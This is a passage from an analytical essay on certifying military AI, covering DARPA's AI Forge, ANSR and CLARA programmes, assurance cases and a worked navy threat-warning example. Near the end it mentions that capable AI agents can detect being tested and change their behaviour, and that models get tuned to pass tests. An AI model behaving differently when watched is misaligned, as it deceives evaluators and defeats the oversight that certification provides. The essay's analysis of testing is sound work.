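This can go wrong at every step. The method may describe the network incorrectly, as several popular methods have done in tests. The engineers' account may hold for recorded tracks but not for a real attack, and the 3% of predictions that failed may include the cases that matter most. The reviewer may have no power to act on the evidence. For example, a ban on neural networks would apply even to one that engineers understood perfectly. Even a reviewer with that power may lack a standard to apply. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* finds that current certification procedures, which were developed around conventional systems, offer little clarity on how to measure AI.

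Evidence also goes out of date. If engineers retrain the network a month after its approval, the explanation describes a model that is no longer on the ship.

### The programme in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the plan, as quoted in Breaking Defense, developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and this "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan treats explanation and prediction as nearly the same thing, but Wood's example of dog handlers suggests that they are different.

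DARPA launched the AI Forge programme in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing AI. *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges, which came partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

DARPA wants interpretability research to go beyond explaining routine cases. Researchers should establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress. When a system fails only after a long series of steps, they should be able to trace the cause without access to the system's internals. DARPA also wants software that automatically writes explanations for different users, but only with continuous checks, because it worries about "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make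 people trust a system too much. The 2017 programme had no comparable requirement to verify explanations.

Some of the challenges are directly about approval. DARPA asks for tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in the field, and for measures of robustness that certification officials can rely on. Another challenge is to record how a system was built and compare the behaviour of successive versions, so that an official can see what has changed since the last approval. This would help when evidence goes out of date. But DARPA also wants systems that keep learning during operations, and an explanation of such a system could be obsolete within hours of the system's approval. DARPA's position is that the benefits of this learning outweigh the risks.

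AI Forge is a young programme and has produced little so far. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for expressions of interest. In late August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Each project could cost up to $1.5 million in the first round and lasts 12 months, so final results are unlikely before autumn 2027. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a fourth research area, AI assurance, which includes how to keep justifying trust in a system as conditions change.

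No approval body appears to use AI Forge's work yet, but the Pentagon's chief AI office is one of its sponsors. The office could build a successful method into the testable requirements that its head must help write under Directive 3000.09. It might also see a new test as another of the obstacles Hegseth wants removed.

### Building the reasons in

DARPA is also funding systems that would produce reasons as they work, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. These systems combine neural networks with programs that reason from written rules. Such programs are easier to check than neural networks but handle messy data badly. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) gives the example of Cyc, a database that has tens of millions of rules about everyday knowledge but is still inadequate for many real tasks.

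Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, give a general form for such hybrids, which in simplified notation is:

output = g(network's output, rule)

In a warning system, the network might estimate the chance that an object is a missile, and g might block the alarm whenever a rule shows that the object is flying away. ANSR aims to combine networks and rules more closely. In one design DARPA sketches, training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and searching for a short program or set of equations that reproduces the data. Engineers could then analyse the program against a written specification.

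DARPA announced the research teams in September 2023, in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*. The agency planned to demonstrate the technology on an autonomous system that would map activity in a crowded city without help. The system would also carry a payload for "effects", a military term that includes strikes, and a human supervisor would control their release.

DARPA's ANSR programme counts a system as trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and attacks, comes with varied evidence about its safety and risks, and behaves predictably when measured against a specification. Explanation is not one of the conditions, although DARPA expects hybrids to be easier to interpret. According to the programme's web page, *ANSR*, engineers can usually repair a learned model only by retraining it, and retraining may not remove the fault. An explanation could therefore give a reviewer a good reason to refuse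 a network without giving the supplier a way to fix it. The page reports no results, though the teams may have published some elsewhere, and it does not name any approval body that uses the work.

Explanation is much more central to a newer programme, CLARA. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". The software must support every conclusion with a logical proof that a computer can check and that someone without training in logic can follow. The software must also have an error rate no higher than that of the best existing system.

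CLARA also sets a numerical limit for readability. Grosof wants explanations in layers, with a limit of ten on how far they expand as the reader unfolds them. If that means ten statements under each step, an explanation with three layers could contain 1,000 statements at the bottom, but an officer following a single line of reasoning would read only 30. A tester could count the statements, so this is the kind of requirement that Russia complained was missing from the UN text, although a low count would not show that the officer had understood them.

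The proofs also depend on assumptions. Suppose a system reasons about 600 yes-or-no statements. Describing how likely every combination is would take about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it takes only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. But if two groups are related in a way the system doesn't account for, like two sensor networks trained on the same flawed simulation, the software could give a valid proof of a wrong probability.

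Grosof gives the example of a rule that a weapon must not attack a target too close to a school bus. A proof could cover this rule, but not whether the network recognizes the bus. Grosof's practical example of readable proofs is a 2015 pilot that checked compliance with a banking regulation, using much tidier inputs than battlefield images. DARPA's *CLARA* argues that building rules into a learned system works better than adding them afterwards, but a proof would still not cover the network's recognition of the bus.

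DARPA (2026) planned to start CLARA on 22 June 2026 and run it for two years. CLARA is basic research, and Grosof leaves work with military testing organisations to later projects, so no approval body could be using it yet. The Pentagon is still paying for work on the underlying mathematics. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports a new five-year, $7.5 million university project on combining learning with rule-based reasoning.

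### What an explanation could add to a weapons review

While DARPA's first programme was still running, Salmanowitz (2018) considered what the programme's success would mean for lawyers in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Legal reviewers assess whether a weapon is unlawful by nature and, if not, whether particular uses would be unlawful. Many experts, including those at the US Defense Department, think an autonomous weapon passes the first test if it has some lawful uses. Explanations would therefore matter mainly for deciding which uses to allow.

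An explanation would help reviewers see the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from soldiers, though Salmanowitz accepts that it would not improve that ability. In simulated tests, reviewers could learn which objects the system had detected, which cues it had prioritised and how it had responded to things it had not encountered before. Lawyers could then spend less time arguing about whether the weapon's behaviour is predictable and more about whether its decisions are accurate enough.

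If a munition that recognises warships has only been tested in the North Atlantic, a cautious lawyer might approve it only for similar waters, without knowing which similarities matter. If engineers showed that it relied mostly on the heat from a ship's funnels, the lawyer could forbid its use near cargo ships with similar engines, and perhaps allow it in warmer seas after a test of that factor alone. The explanation would change the conditions of the approval more than the decision to approve.

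Two of Salmanowitz's other suggestions are less convincing. One is to program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria, such as an acceptable number of civilians nearby. But an unfaithful explanation could meet the criteria while the network attacked for some other reason. Salmanowitz also expects explanations to clarify accountability, because an operator who had studied them before delegating a task could be held responsible for that choice. That seems fair if the explanations were true. If they were wrong and the operator could not have known, the responsibility should lie with whoever certified the method. Salmanowitz acknowledged that the whole argument depended on DARPA's programme succeeding, and the programme's mixed results support the modest version of the argument better than the ambitious one.

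### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from the Pentagon's chief AI office, the non-profit MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a procedure for building assurance cases. The overall claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will work as intended without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The developers divide this into smaller claims and collect evidence for each. Reviewers then examine the argument, and the system counts as assured only once the people concerned have accepted it.

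For the ship's warning network, the smaller claims and their evidence might be:

- It detects nearly all attacks, according to trials with target drones and simulated missiles.
- It rarely mistakes civilian aircraft for threats, according to a year of recorded traffic.
- It will behave similarly in a crisis, according to a tested explanation or a mathematical proof.
- It will stay that way, because engineers will repeat the tests after every update.

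In this case, an explanation supports only one of the claims, and other evidence could support that claim instead. Kapusta and colleagues likewise describe explainability as a way to control some risks, since it can help users avoid accidents. Their approach depends on what an explanation is for, whereas a general duty to explain can be met with an explanation that serves no purpose.

Assurance cases can also cover the risk of escalation, which legal reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues define harm to include damage to society and to the mission, so an accidental war would certainly count. The procedure applies to any AI system, including software that only gives advice, which the American directive on weapons leaves out.

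The main weakness of the procedure Kapusta and colleagues propose is that it sets no pass mark. Developers choose the methods and set the criteria by which others judge the system, so a supplier in a hurry could write claims that are easy to prove. An independent office could prevent this by setting the claims and thresholds before testing begins. The procedure is still a proposal, and Kapusta and colleagues accept that it needs more detail before anyone can use it.

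### Three candidates for one ship

Which algorithms are approved depends heavily on the type of rule. Suppose a navy needs threat-warning software for a ship that patrols a strait near a busy airport, where about 20,000 civilian aircraft pass each year. The navy wants software that misses no more than 5% of simulated attacks and raises no more than five false alarms a year.

The rule-based tracker is completely readable. It misses 8% of attacks and raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 civilian aircraft, or 20 false alarms a year.

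The explained network misses 3% and raises two false alarms a year. Engineers have tested their account of what the network relies on, and they correctly predict its response to 97% of altered tracks.

The unexplained network misses 2% and raises four false alarms a year. Nobody knows what it relies on, but engineers have proved that it never raises an alarm for an aircraft above 3,000 metres and climbing, which includes most airliners that have just left the airport.

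The navy could ban neural networks, ban unexplained models, or require candidate algorithms to meet the performance targets and provide evidence of any kind about conditions the trials did not cover.

| Candidate | Ban on neural networks | Ban on unexplained models | Test that accepts several kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tracker | Admitted | Admitted | Refused, because it makes too many errors |
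| Explained network | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| Unexplained network with proven limits | Refused | Refused | Admitted, if another system watches for climbing threats |

The ban on neural networks is easy to apply, but it leaves the navy with the candidate that makes the most mistakes of both kinds.

The ban on unexplained models permits the best-understood network, but it also permits the tracker, because a model only has to be readable. It excludes the other network, even though engineers have shown that this network will never raise an alarm about a departing airliner, one of its worst possible errors, when the aircraft is climbing above 3,000 metres. For the best-understood network, they have only a 97% prediction rate, and a departing airliner could be among the other 3% of cases.

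The evidence test gives the most sensible results here, but it requires much more of the reviewers, who have to compare a prediction rate with a proof without a common scale. The detection figures for both networks also come from simulated attacks, and neither the explanation nor the proof shows that the simulation was realistic. The results also depend heavily on the thresholds. If the navy had accepted 10% of attacks missed and 20 false alarms a year, the tracker would have passed.

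*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes a different filter. A system would receive extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that poses AI-specific risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and helps make or advise on decisions about lethal force. This sensibly includes advisory software. In the navy's case, the filter would select both networks for close examination but not the tracker, so it would need to supplement a performance test that applies to every candidate.

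An evidence test can be strict. In nuclear warning, the navy's targets would be far too loose, and no developer could show that any of these candidates had rare enough false alarms. A test that put the burden of proof on the developer would then exclude the networks as firmly as Saltini's moratorium, and might exclude the existing rule-based software too.

### Explanations as a licence

An explanation test can do harm if officials treat a pass as permission to use a network. Suppose suppliers offer 100 networks, 20 of which have a dangerous hidden fault, and the test exposes 60% of the faulty networks and passes 95% of the sound ones. A complete ban would admit no networks, while the test would admit 76 sound ones and 8 faulty ones, so about 10% of the approved networks would be dangerous. If suppliers then learned to satisfy the test without removing the faults, and it exposed only 20% of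 the faulty networks, about 17% of those approved would be dangerous. That is little better than the 20% that would result from approving all 100, but every approved network would now have a certificate.

*Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) warns against treating explainable AI as another "tick-box" in military development. It supports military standards and licences for explainability, but calls for independent oversight because standards written by companies and contractors could reflect their own interests. Government sponsors have interests too, and DARPA hopes that AI Forge will speed up the adoption of AI. If a programme measured its success by the number of approvals, its staff would have little reason to look for weaknesses in its methods.

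Suppliers may tune a model to a test without meaning to cheat. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a weapon that engineers train on many climates but test only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve its results, they fit it more closely to the test area, and it may perform worse in the tropics even though its training data included them. Capable AI agents can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which is why DARPA wants tests that change over time and disrupt the system's surroundings without warning.

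GovSignals tells AI Forge teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. This is good for science because outsiders can find flaws in a method, but suppliers and foreign governments could also use the published work to prepare for a test. Reviewers could publish the method but keep the test cases secret.

An enemy could also use the explanations. The rule-based tracker is the easiest of the navy's candidates to evade, because anyone who obtains a copy can read the speed that triggers an alarm and fly just under that speed. The proof about the unexplained network is almost as useful to an attacker, since it describes a flight path on which the network is guaranteed not to raise an alarm, so the navy would need another system to watch for climbing threats. DARPA expects hostile AI to probe systems thousands of times a second, and each probe would reveal more if the system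 gave reasons for its answers.

A navy could limit this risk by giving reviewers the full explanation and keeping most of it off the ship. The crew would then have less information for judging an alarm. A foreign government would also find the approval harder to trust, because the navy would have the most reason to hide the evidence that government would most want to see.

### When a strict rule keeps out a safer system

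Refusing a system can also cause harm, though this is harder to see because nobody investigates an accident that a rejected system would have prevented. Suppose ten of the navy's ships patrol similar straits for ten years. They would have 2,000 false alarms with the tracker and 200 with the explained network. If crews wrongly fire on one false alarm in 1,000, the tracker would lead to about two attacks on civilian aircraft, compared with 0.2 for the network. The tracker would also miss five more missiles in every 100. A ban on neural networks would therefore lead to more wrongful attacks and more missed missiles, even if its supporters had adopted it to prevent such accidents.

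The comparison assumes that crews react to both systems the same way. A crew that hears 20 false alarms a year learns to doubt them, while one that hears two may come to believe every alarm. If crews fired on one in 100 of the network's false alarms, the network would also lead to about two mistaken attacks and lose its advantage. The approval should therefore set rules for what the crew may do after an alarm, such as requiring confirmation from a second sensor before they fire.

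The navy could learn more without taking that risk by running the refused network silently. The network would receive the same data as the approved system and record its alarms without showing them to the crew. Ten ships would record about 200,000 civilian aircraft in a year, enough to estimate the network's false-alarm rate fairly well and to check whether the engineers' explanation still predicted its behaviour on real traffic. The trial would show much less about how well the network detects attacks, because the ships might not meet a real one for years. A strict rule could allow such trials and set a date for reviewers to look at the results.
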